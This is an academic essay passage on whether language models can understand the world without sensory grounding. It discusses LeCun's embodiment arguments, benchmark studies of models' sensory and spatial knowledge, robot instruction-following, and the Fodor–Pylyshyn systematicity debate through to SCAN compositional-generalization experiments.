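In *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), Yonatan Bisk and colleagues sorted the sources a language system can learn from into five increasingly broad "world scopes": a small collection of text, the text of the internet, perception, physical action and social interaction. Each is supposed to supply something that the narrower ones cannot. For example, a learner might read that eggs break easily but have to pick some up to find out how hard to grip them. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, summarize the position as the view that utterances get their meaning from shared experience of the world.

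Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun went further in their 2022 essay *AI and the Limits of Language*. They argued that people never put most of what they know into words, and that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, has often supported this with a comparison. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes him as saying that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through the eyes as the biggest language model has through text, though a person would need half a million years to read that text. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Xie and Alanwar cite estimates that the eyes send the brain roughly 10⁷ bits per second, which gives

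16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10⁷ bits ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴ bits

or about 70 trillion bytes. A model trained on trillions of tokens, at a few bytes each, gets a broadly similar amount.

The arithmetic is fine, but the amount of data is a poor measure of how much a learner can get out of it, because most of what a child sees at one moment is the same as a moment earlier. LeCun adds that blind children rely on touch, but the same estimates put touch at about a tenth of the rate of vision, and blind children do not grow up less intelligent. So a learner evidently doesn't need the full 70 trillion bytes, though it may still need some experience of the world.

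### The object on the table

LeCun also made a testable prediction in 2022. He said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, points out that a year later GPT-4 could easily reason about such physical interactions.

Models trained only on text can also answer many questions about the physical world, which matters because LeCun could reply that GPT-4's training included images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people should be able to answer by imagining an experience. One asks whether frying fish is louder than steaming it, and another asks which of four fruits has the roughest skin. On the questions about sound, touch, taste and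 smell, the text-only model Qwen2-72B-Instruct was right 86% of the time, compared with 88% for a group of graduate students. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was trained on text and images but not on smells or tastes, scored 92%.

LeCun's mistake was probably to assume that text can teach a fact only by stating it. People rarely write that objects on a table move when the table does, but a model could infer this from the many descriptions of people bumping into tables and spilling coffee.

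The questions about vision were much harder for the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 60% of them right and the students 85%. The models did worst on shapes, symbols and the positions of body parts, as when a question asked which way the opening faces in the bottom half of a 3 that someone has cut across the middle. (It faces left. Claude chose up.)

Yang and colleagues compared four text-only models with versions that developers had trained further on images, and found an average gain of only 2.3 percentage points. If these failures came from never having seen anything, training on images should have helped more. They suggest that models learn from captioned photographs what things look like, but not how they change when someone folds or turns them. Training GPT-4o mini on some of the questions raised its overall score on the others from 58% to 79%, but it reached only 67% on the three spatial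 categories, against 91% for people. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The pattern is still hard for the sensory theory to explain, because the models did best on taste, smell, sound and touch, the senses they had no experience of.

### Thinkers without senses

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that thinking does not require senses. He claims there could be "pure thinkers", beings that can think but cannot sense anything. Such a being might do mathematics or reflect on its own existence. In the eleventh century, Avicenna imagined a similar case, a man who comes into existence floating in empty air and has no sensations but still knows that he exists. If pure thinkers are possible, then a language model's lack of senses does not show that it cannot think or understand.

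Barsalou's followers would answer that the floating man has no concepts to think with. They might add that the thought experiment is misleading, because we imagine his position using concepts we acquired through our senses. This seems a fair worry about Avicenna's man, but it doesn't establish that concepts must come from the senses. Chalmers's argument is also limited, since a pure thinker could be possible even if training on text would not produce one.

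People born blind offer some evidence about whether meaning depends on the senses, although they lack only one sense. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight represented colour concepts much as sighted people did. Blind people also learn a good deal about shape, texture and size, partly from what others tell them. But Kim and colleagues found in 2019 that people born blind had trouble sorting animals by colour, as Yang and colleagues note.

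The blind participants' trouble with colour may not reflect a limit on what language can teach, because colour was also the feature that sighted people found easiest to describe in words. The blind participants seemed to work out what animals look like from facts about their kind and habitat, rather than remembering descriptions. That works better for texture than for colour, since knowing that an animal is a mammal suggests that it has fur but not whether the fur is brown. A language model has been trained on far more descriptions of animals than anyone hears in a lifetime, so it should have less trouble with their colours. But blind people also touch and hear things, so studying them can't show what a learner with no senses could manage.

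Another group of patients, people with severe aphasia, provides evidence for LeCun's side. Xie and Alanwar point out that these patients have lost most of their language but can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about what others are thinking. Human thought therefore doesn't take place entirely in language. But a system might still learn to think by training on language, since a learner need not think in the medium it learned from.

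### Rating words by smell and touch

Xu and colleagues looked for differences between models and people across a large vocabulary, using two collections of human ratings that had 4,442 words in common. In one, 829 people rated words on seven features not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience things through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body.

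The researchers gave the same tasks to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. When they asked how strongly the model experienced a word through the senses or movement, it kept answering that it had no body, so they asked about "human beings" instead. They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with one another. The table shows on how many features they found no evidence that the model did worse.

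| Model | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers also compared which words the models and people treated as similar when all the features in a group were considered together. "Pasta" and "roses" both have a strong smell, for instance, but "pasta" is closer to "noodles" once taste and appearance are included. Agreement between the models and people was again highest for the non-sensorimotor features. For OpenAI's models, it was slightly lower for the senses and much lower for movement, while for Google's models it was about equally low for both. Xu and colleagues suggest that agreement on movement may be low because people seldom describe their movements in detail, or because concepts of movement depend more on having a body.

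They also found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly in features related to vision, and that Gemini improved on PaLM in the same way, though to a lesser extent. Training on images might explain this, since GPT-4 and Gemini had it and the other two did not. But each pair also differed in many other ways. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed comparably to GPT-4, so some of GPT-4's advantage may have come from being a better model overall.

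A model may score low on this test because it lacks the knowledge or because the question failed to draw that knowledge out. Xu and colleagues' own checks give a reason to suspect the second explanation. GPT-4's ratings of how much people experience things through actions of the hand and arm had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On a separate set of ratings about grasping, the correlation was 0.88. The two sets used different questions and did not cover all the same words, but it would be odd for a model to know which things people can grasp but not which ones involve the hands.

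*Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (Chen, Parti and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether text contains the information. The study collected ratings from 378 Mandarin speakers and used a simple statistical method to predict those ratings from representations derived only from language. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.62 with the ratings across the 11 sensory and motor features. The new ratings correlated about as strongly with an earlier set from other Mandarin speakers, although that set covered only 664 nouns. The predictions were better for sight and hearing than for taste and smell.

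### Drawing out what a model knows

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tried to improve GPT-4o mini's sensory and motor ratings of words. The original ratings were poor, and its ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight had a slightly negative correlation with human ones. The researchers trained the model on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. The agreement between the model's pattern of similarities and the human pattern rose from 0.192 to 0.724.

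Training on ratings of some words can't teach a model what the things named by other words smell like. The model must already have known enough about the test words to rate them, and the training presumably taught it how people use the scale. The gains also carried over between languages. Training on Dutch ratings raised agreement on English words to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but agreement about movement also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345.

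In the same study, when Wu and colleagues trained the model on Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions instead, its ratings barely improved. The questions would probably have helped more if the model had a general store of bodily knowledge that any relevant training could unlock. Training on ratings may have taught the model how to produce good ratings and little else. Even then, the model had to produce those ratings from information it already had.

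With abstract words, there is a similar difference between the information models have and what they produce unprompted. Chlapanis and colleagues asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". They sorted the answers into sensory and motor experience, inner states and emotions, social life, and associations between words. The models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did. The researchers then measured how closely each model matched people in the kinds of properties it listed for each word. The highest correlation was about 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people, and larger models did not match people any better.

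The models did much better than in free listing when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate how strongly words relate to things like colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's, against a human ceiling of about 0.87, and larger models scored higher. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human ceiling for ratings but only 32% for free listing.

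The evidence therefore suggests that the models have the knowledge but the task does not draw it out, at least for the kind of knowledge that ratings measure. Free listing supports the cognitive-model claim, since a person who hears "justice" apparently thinks of different things from those a model lists. It is much weaker evidence about capability, because nobody had asked the models to list what a person would list. But the ratings can't show that the models know everything experience teaches, since someone could know that roses smell strong and still be unable to pick one out by smell.

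### Robots that follow instructions

Robots provide a better test of practical skill. Many recent ones use a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from text and images on the web. They then collect demonstrations, often by having people steer a robot by remote control, and train the model to predict what the person did at each moment:

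P(actionₜ | imagesₜ, instruction)

A robot arm's action can be described by seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for turning it, and one for opening or closing the gripper. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, divided the range of each number into 256 steps and output each step as a token, much as a language model produces words. Newer models, such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5, can produce a short stretch of smooth movement at once.

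This is the top-down route, which starts with language and connects it to the world later. Harnad thought it was not viable, but it works better than he expected. When someone asked RT-2 to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur, though no demonstration had taught it to do so. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier model that lacked the same web training. In 2025, Physical Intelligence showed π0.5 tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

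But a robot can learn to act without learning to use the words in its instructions. Xie and Alanwar tested this in 2026 by giving robot models instructions that conflicted with the scene. In one set of scenes, several tasks were possible and only the instruction identified the right one. A model trained on these scenes followed the instruction 97% of the time. In another set, each layout was always paired with the same task during training. A model with the same design, trained on these scenes, never carried out the new task when the researchers changed the instruction. A single model trained on both sets performed almost the same, with a success rate of 98% on the first set and 0% on the second.

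π0.5 did somewhat better on the conflicting instructions. It carried out the new task in 28% of attempts and completed neither task in 42%, which leaves about 30% in which it did what the layout suggested. These are low scores for following simple instructions, and they came from systems that have cameras and control robot bodies. During training the words had told the models nothing that the scene did not already show, so the models had no reason to learn from them. Perception and action are therefore not enough to connect words to the world. The training also has to include situations in which getting the words wrong leads to the wrong action.

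### Learning by watching

LeCun favours another way to give machines experience. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun* episode (2022), he argued that babies learn how the world works mostly by watching it, and that this is why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. A new driver knows without trying it that steering towards a cliff will send the car over the edge. LeCun wanted machines to learn this kind of thing by predicting what happens next in videos. He said that nobody had really succeeded at this yet, and that the most intelligent AI systems had less common sense than a house cat.

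A language model can give every word in its vocabulary a probability, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. A network that has to predict every pixel wastes capacity on details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

A world model is a network that predicts how a situation will change, often depending on what someone does. One solution to the problem of detail is to predict a summary of the next frames instead of the frames themselves. Meta used this approach in V-JEPA 2, which it released in 2025. The network first learned from more than a million hours of internet video by filling in the representations of missing parts. Meta's researchers then trained it on about 62 hours of video from a robot arm, along with the arm's movements, so that it could predict the effect of an action. To make the robot do something, they showed it a picture of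 the goal. The system considered many sequences of actions and looked for the one that would

minimize distance(predicted state after a₁, …, aₙ ; goal state)

It then carried out the first action, looked again and made a new plan. In laboratories that had supplied no training data, it picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts.

This result supports LeCun's view of how to build robots. The network learned enough from videos that it needed only a few days' worth of robot data, a bit like the teenager who needs only 20 hours of driving. But IBM quotes him making a stronger claim: "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text." That may be true of robot tasks such as moving cups, but V-JEPA 2's success gives no reason to believe it about mathematics or law.

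### Work that still needs a body

The sensory barrier no longer applies to most work that people do with words. Models can answer questions about physical situations, and where their answers still differ from people's, as with free associations, the difference rarely affects the work. Some jobs do require sensing. A cook has to taste the soup, and a machine can't learn from reading how much salt is in a particular pot. But it may need only a good salt sensor for that, not a human sense of taste.

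The barrier remains for physical work in unfamiliar places. In a 2024 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun complained that machines could not learn to clear a dinner table and fill a dishwasher as any ten-year-old can. Robots have become much better at housework since then, but an 80% success rate at moving cups would be too low for restaurant work. Nursing and plumbing are harder still because they involve force, touch and soft or hidden objects that a camera doesn't capture well.

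Driving suggests that this need not last. In 2022 LeCun used self-driving cars as an example of what machines could not learn to do properly, but companies such as Waymo now carry paying passengers in cars with no one at the wheel. Those cars need sensors and a great deal of driving data, so experience did matter for driving. Building them took years of engineering but did not require a machine that understands roads the way a human driver does.

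## The systematicity argument against neural networks

Connecting a neural network to cameras and arms would not answer the complaint of Fodor and Pylyshyn, which concerns how thoughts fit together. Their argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry, and human abilities come in clusters like this nearly everywhere.
2. This is no coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain why it happens, not just allow it to happen.
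3. The explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
4. The representations in a neural network have no such parts.
5. So a network either leaves the clusters unexplained or explains them by acting as a symbol system, in which case the symbol system does the explaining.

The third step relies on the language-of-thought hypothesis, which Fodor had defended in a 1975 book. According to this hypothesis, people think in an inner code whose symbols combine as words do in sentences. The code need not be a spoken language, so animals could have one too.

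Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued from productivity, the apparently unlimited range of human thought, but opponents could reply that nobody ever has more than a finite number of thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore relied mainly on systematicity, which is harder to deny because the examples are short sentences that everyone understands.

### Parts that do some work

They compared two simple machines that infer "A" from "A and B". The first is a symbol system with a tape. Whenever a string of the form "P and Q" appears on the tape, the machine writes P. The same rule takes it from "C and D" to "C", and so on for any strings.

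The second machine is a network. A node (a unit or group of units) labelled "A and B" stands for that statement, and a connection from it activates another node labelled "A". The network draws the same inference, but the first node does not contain the second. The labels are only for our benefit, and the network would run the same way if we swapped them. To get from "C and D" to "C", it needs another connection, which it may not have. Such a network could simplify statements with three parts but not those with two, or only some arbitrary set of statements. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that we never meet minds like that.

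Adding nodes that combine a person with a role, such as "John as the one acting" and "Mary as the one acted on", would not fully solve the problem. The thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally would still activate exactly the same nodes as the thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. More specific nodes, such as "John as the one who loves Mary", would separate the two thoughts, but the network would soon need about as many nodes as there are sentences. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has roughly as many twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

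The network lacks variable binding, a way to attach any value to any role, such as marking Jerry as the one who loves.

Fodor and Pylyshyn were making a claim about how to model cognition. They accepted that a neural network can implement any computer, and that the brain's neurons might run a symbol system. They also allowed that someone could build a systematic network by hand, adding a node for "Paul loves Jerry" whenever there was one for "Jerry loves Paul". They objected that this would not explain why nature produces only systematic minds, but an engineer who wants a machine that understands both sentences doesn't need that explanation.

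### Marcus's prediction

The psychologist Gary Marcus turned the argument into a claim about what networks would fail to do. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described training a simple network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0:

1010 → 1010
0100 → 0100
1110 → 1110
0000 → 0000

He then asked what the network would do with 1111. A person who has seen these examples will probably say 1111, but the network typically outputs 1110.

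The reason lies in how such a network learns. In a common training method, each weight changes by an amount proportional to the error and to the activity of the unit that feeds it:

change in weight = learning rate × error × input

The last input digit was 0 throughout training, so the weights leading from it never changed. The unit for the last output digit learned to produce 0 whatever the other digits were. Each output unit had its own weights, so what the others learned about copying did not transfer to this one. The network learned four separate mappings, one for each digit, while the person learned a rule about a variable, "the output is x when the input is x", which covers every x.

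Marcus thought people acquire such rules very early. He and his colleagues reported in 1999 that seven-month-old infants who listened for two minutes to patterns like "ga ti ga" could then distinguish "wo fe wo" from "wo fe fe", though these syllables were new to them.

In 2001, Gary Marcus criticized networks with no built-in way of operating on variables, and he allowed that other networks might do better. By 2018, in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, he argued that developers would have to supplement deep learning with other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence. Unlike the argument it grew out of, this is a claim about capability that trained networks can refute.

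Marcus was right about the copying network, but the failure depends on each output having its own weights. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, and attention can carry a token from one position to another, so what it learns about copying the first digit can also apply to the last. Marcus could reply that transformers succeed here because their designers gave them something close to a variable. That description seems reasonable, but it also means that a network can overcome this obstacle without explicit symbols or rules.

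### Multiplying names by roles

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist who worked on neural networks, gave the most influential reply to the charge that networks have no parts. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), he explained that the work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He represented both names and roles as vectors, and bound a name to a role by multiplying the two vectors.

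Let Jerry be (1, 0) and Paul be (0, 1). If a network represents a sentence by adding up the names in it, it loses track of who loves whom:

Jerry loves Paul = (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1)
Paul loves Jerry = (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1)

Now give the roles vectors as well, with (1, 0) for the lover and (0, 1) for the loved. The tensor product of a name and a role, written with the sign ⊗, is the grid of numbers that results from multiplying every number in the name by every number in the role. Each number in the name produces one row. With a stroke between the top row and the bottom row, the two sentences become:

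Jerry ⊗ lover + Paul ⊗ loved = (1 0 / 0 0) + (0 0 / 0 1) = (1 0 / 0 1)
Paul ⊗ lover + Jerry ⊗ loved = (0 0 / 1 0) + (0 1 / 0 0) = (0 1 / 1 0)

The grids differ, and we can recover the names from them. To find the lover, multiply each row by the lover vector, number by number, and add up the results. In the first grid, the top row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. The answer is (1, 0), which is Jerry. The same steps applied to the second grid give (0, 1), which is Paul. (The verb is the same in both sentences, so the example leaves it out, but it could have a vector and a role of its own.)

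In this example each role has its own column, so the method amounts to putting names in labelled boxes. But the method also works when the patterns overlap. Let Jerry and the lover role both be (1, 1), and let Paul and the loved role both be (1, −1). Then:

Jerry loves Paul = (1 1 / 1 1) + (1 −1 / −1 1) = (2 0 / 0 2)
Paul loves Jerry = (1 1 / −1 −1) + (1 −1 / 1 −1) = (2 0 / 0 −2)

Neither role has its own column now, but multiplying the first grid by the lover vector gives (2, 2), which we divide by two to recover the vector for Jerry.

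Smolensky showed in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* that recovery is exact as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. When there are too many roles for that, the answers gradually blur together. Similar roles can also have similar vectors, which lets a network apply what it has learned about one role to another. However, the grids grow quickly when one thought sits inside another, as in "Mary knows that Jerry loves Paul". If every vector has ten numbers, a single binding takes 100 numbers, and binding the result to a further role takes 1,000.

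### Are the parts really there?

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, replied that Smolensky faced the same dilemma as other connectionists. If the parts of his vectors had causal effects, he had implemented a language of thought, and if they did not, he had not explained systematicity. They argued that the parts had no effects. In a symbol system, a part is present whenever the whole is, as the word "Jerry" is present on the page whenever "Jerry loves Paul" is. But a network that stores (2 0 / 0 2) does not also store its part (1 1 / 1 1). It holds four numbers, two of them zero, and only those numbers can cause anything.

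This objection assumes that something must have its own location to have its own effects, but a piano chord gives reason to doubt this. The notes combine into a single pattern of air pressure, and no stretch of the air belongs to just one of them, yet a tuning fork across the room will respond only to its own note. Multiplying the grid by the lover vector picks out Jerry in much the same way, and Smolensky described a network that can do this. If Paul had been the lover, the network would have produced Paul instead.

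A network may not even need to extract the parts. In 1990 David Chalmers trained one network to compress sentences into vectors, and another to turn the vectors for active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", into the vectors for their passive versions. The second network succeeded with sentences it had not seen in training, without unpacking the vectors into words.

Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, objected that Smolensky's vectors merely encode the tree structures of a classical theory, and that structures which cause nothing cannot explain anything. By contrast, Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, used tensor products to argue that networks can explain systematicity without implementing a classical system. In 1994, *On being systematically connectionist* reported that no major supporter of the classical view had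 yet conceded in print that networks had met the challenge.

By then the dispute was partly about what to call a structured network. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) noted that researchers had been building structured representations into networks for years, so structure could not be what divided the two sides. The fourth premise is therefore false of networks in general. It was true of many networks in the 1980s, but whether it is true of a given network today depends on what that network has learned.

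### What symbols leave unexplained

Fodor and McLaughlin's second objection was that tensor products make systematicity possible but not inevitable. Someone could build a network that multiplies Jerry by both roles and Paul by only one. Such a network could represent "Jerry loves Paul" but not "Paul loves Jerry".

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, in *The Systematicity Arguments* (2003), argued that symbol systems have the same problem. Consider a program with these rules:

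Sentence → Lover + "loves" + Beloved
Lover → "Jerry"
Beloved → "Paul"

A symbol system can have sentences with parts, and rules that respond to how the parts fit together, and still produce "Jerry loves Paul" but not "Paul loves Jerry". To make it systematic, we have to add the assumption that any name can fill either role. Fodor and Pylyshyn added it by supposing that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases and that a noun phrase can go on either side of the verb. They also cited the psychologist Steven Pinker's evidence that children never go through a stage of treating subjects and objects as different kinds of phrase. This is a good reason to believe the assumption, but it does not explain why a mind built from symbols had to satisfy it.

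Aizawa's point seems right, so neither side can demand that the other guarantee systematicity. Symbols still explain systematicity better than a network with a separate node for every thought, because one assumption covers every name. But Smolensky's network also requires only one assumption, that it can multiply any name by any role. Evolution or learning could plausibly produce the required ability in either case, since an animal that can recognize a dog chasing a cat will sooner or later see a cat chasing a dog.

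### How systematic people are

Some critics rejected the first premise instead, and *Systematicity redux* defends it against them. To judge the premise, we need a way to tell whether a mind combines parts or has memorized a long list.

*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a test from the philosopher Gareth Evans. He imagined a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, such as "is bald" and "is happy", which together make 100 sentences. One speaker might know what the 20 words mean and how to combine them, while another might have learned the 100 sentences separately. They would say and understand the same things. But suppose we teach each of them a new name in a single sentence, "Zed is bald". Only the first speaker will then understand "Zed is happy".

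People pass this test so easily that they hardly notice it. If somebody tells you that a blicket bit the postman, you can wonder at once whether the postman bit the blicket. Fodor and Pylyshyn conjectured that if you can teach an animal to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, you can also teach it to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They expected exceptions only where a particular pattern has special importance for the animal, such as the shape of a predator.

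Their claim about reasoning is less secure. They predicted that people who can make one inference can generally make others of the same logical type. The psychologist Peter Wason tested something close to this in the 1960s. In a common version of his task, people see four cards showing D, K, 3 and 7, and the rule "If a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". They have to say which cards to turn over to check the rule. The answer is D and 7, and only about one person in ten gets it right. But when Griggs and Cox asked students in 1982 to check a rule that beer drinkers must be over 19, nearly three-quarters correctly chose the person drinking beer and the 16-year-old.

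Defenders of the premise can argue that the two tasks differ, because one involves judging whether a rule is true and the other involves finding who is breaking it. They can also argue that people have the general ability but unfamiliar material interferes with it. Either argument may be correct, but defenders of language models can make the second one about the models with equal justification.

People therefore seem highly systematic in what they can think and understand, but much less so in the conclusions they draw. A theory that guaranteed perfectly systematic reasoning would describe them poorly.

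### Whether "mere implementation" matters

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a network that is systematic only because it implements a symbol system adds nothing new to psychology. They compared this to geology, which has its own principles even though rocks consist of molecules, so a model of the molecules does not replace the theory of rocks.

This side of the dilemma doesn't undermine the capability claim, since human-level performance doesn't depend on how a system achieves it. A network of this kind might even support Newell and Simon's view that general intelligence requires a symbol system.

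Smolensky warned that networks built only to run symbolic programs would be faster and better at surviving hardware faults, but "just as brittle" as the programs. This was a reasonable worry in 1990, when symbolic programs often failed in situations their programmers had not foreseen. He wanted networks to represent structure but still process it as they usually do, by weighing many soft constraints at once.

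Even if a set of weights that implements variable binding exists, training may not find it. A network might instead learn an approximation that works for sentences of ordinary length but fails on longer ones. So the philosophical dispute doesn't settle Marcus's challenge, which becomes a question about what training produces.

### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

Researchers have run many experiments to test whether neural networks are systematic, often presenting them as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), Vegner, de Souza and colleagues object that most of these experiments test only behavioural systematicity, which means handling new combinations correctly. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representational systematicity, which means having internal states with reusable parts that the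 system's processes respond to.

Animals can pass a test that seems to require a concept without using that concept. In one such test, an experimenter shows an animal two identical shapes and asks it to choose between another pair of identical shapes and a pair of different shapes. Choosing the identical pair seems to require the concept of sameness, but later experiments found that some animals were responding to how much variety each set of items contained, without comparing the items with one another.

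How much a success proves also depends on how new the combinations are. Vegner and colleagues use three levels that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994:

- A weakly systematic learner can handle familiar words in new combinations, but only if it has met each word in the same grammatical position before. After training on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it can cope with "Mary loves John".
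- A quasi-systematic learner can also do this inside embedded clauses, as in "Jim knows that Mary loves John", if it has seen simpler sentences with the same words in the same positions.
- A strongly systematic learner can handle a word in a position where it has never met it. It might have seen "Jim" only as an object and still understand "Jim loves Mary".

Hadley thought people were closest to the third level. A test that requires only the first level can make a network look more humanlike than it is.

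If a good test does demand systematicity, success is evidence of systematic representations, though Vegner and colleagues want researchers to confirm this by examining the network's internal activity. Systematic behaviour without systematic representations would be the most interesting result, because it would answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge outright. A network that fails a good test either lacks the right representations or has them but can't use them, like an infant who knows that a toy is under the cloth but doesn't reach for it.

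Representations also bear on the capability claim. Nobody can test every combination, so someone deciding whether to rely on a network needs some reason to expect it to succeed on untested ones. Evidence about its representations can provide that reason, much as knowing that a student has learned long multiplication is a better reason to expect correct answers to new problems than a page of correct answers is.

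### The language of thought today

The language-of-thought hypothesis still has defenders, but they now argue for it differently. Russin and colleagues recount that philosophers and cognitive scientists once considered compositional mechanisms "the only game in town" for explaining human thought. In 2023 Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum published the more modestly titled *The Best Game in Town*. They rely more on experiments than on systematicity, and they do not claim that all thinking takes place in a language of thought.

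They describe a language of thought by six properties that tend to occur together:

- It has separate parts.
- A part stays the same whichever role it fills.
- It applies predicates to things, as in "the ball is red".
- It has logical operators such as "not" and "or".
- Many different kinds of inference can use its contents.
- It represents abstract categories, not just particular appearances.

They find signs of these properties in vision, in infants and other animals, and in the quick judgements people make without deliberate thought. For example, people who have briefly seen several objects may forget one object's colour but remember which way it was tilted. This suggests that memory records the two features separately rather than as a single picture.

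This is better evidence than the old argument from systematicity because it does not assume that there is no alternative. It supports the view that human minds use structured representations. But it doesn't show that they use explicit symbols, since tensor products also have separable parts that stay the same from role to role. Nor does it show that a trained network must lack structured representations. According to Millière and Buckner, researchers have found signs of compositional structure in the vectors of some transformers, and still debate whether those networks implement a classical system. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* had already argued that the supposed neural-network counterexamples did not refute the language-of-thought hypothesis, even though Fodor and Pylyshyn's own argument for it failed. If so, a network could reach human level without refuting the hypothesis, by developing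 its own language of thought.

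## Experiments on recombining known parts

Large language models are poorly suited to testing whether networks can recombine what they know. A model that understands "The heron sued the dentist" may have worked out the meaning from the parts, but it has also read many other sentences of the same form. As Millière and Buckner explain, researchers therefore train networks on small artificial languages, where they control everything the network sees and can hold back some combinations for the test. A network that handles these new combinations correctly shows compositional generalization.

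### Learning to jump

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced the best-known of these languages, SCAN. Its 13 words form 20,910 commands, and a network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions:

jump opposite left and walk thrice → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

"Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, and "thrice" applies only to the walking. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which process a command one word at a time and were the usual design for language before the transformer. They tried 180 configurations and split the commands into training and test sets in several ways.

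| What the test required | Best score |
|---|---|
| New commands chosen at random | 99.8% |
| Action sequences longer than any in training | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" in combinations, after training on it only by itself | 90.3% |
| "Jump" in combinations, after training on it only by itself | 1.2% |

The first result shows that networks can recombine familiar pieces after training on surprisingly few examples. A network trained on 4% of the commands got about 93% of the others right.

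The networks did much worse on longer sequences, partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to continue to the correct length, its score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

In the "jump" test, the training data showed what "jump" means by itself and how "walk", "run" and "look" combine with the other words. Anyone who learns a new verb "dax" immediately understands "dax twice", but the networks almost never managed the equivalent. They did better with "turn left" because its action, LTURN, also occurs in the answers to commands like "walk left", so they had seen how to use it. Even then, some of their mistakes were bizarre. One network got "jump right and turn left twice" right and "jump right and turn left" wrong. Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks had not extracted rules such as

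translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x)

which would apply to "jump" as soon as a network learned what it meant.

One defense of the networks is that their training data was misleading. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization, and *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out that the biases these networks memorized are present in the training set. A learner that sees "jump" ten thousand times but never sees "jump twice" might reasonably infer that the word doesn't combine with others. Some English words are restricted in this way, such as "main", which we use in "the main reason" but not in "this reason is main".

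This excuse is only partly convincing. Lake and Baroni also added some combinations with "jump" to the training data. With eight of them, the best network got only 38.3% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The networks could learn how "jump" behaves, but they needed far more examples than a person would.

A recurrent network that processed grammar and meaning separately did substantially better on SCAN than other recurrent networks. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, also did better than recurrent ones, but that their errors were unsystematic, which suggested that they had not fully learned any of the rules.

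### New words and new structures

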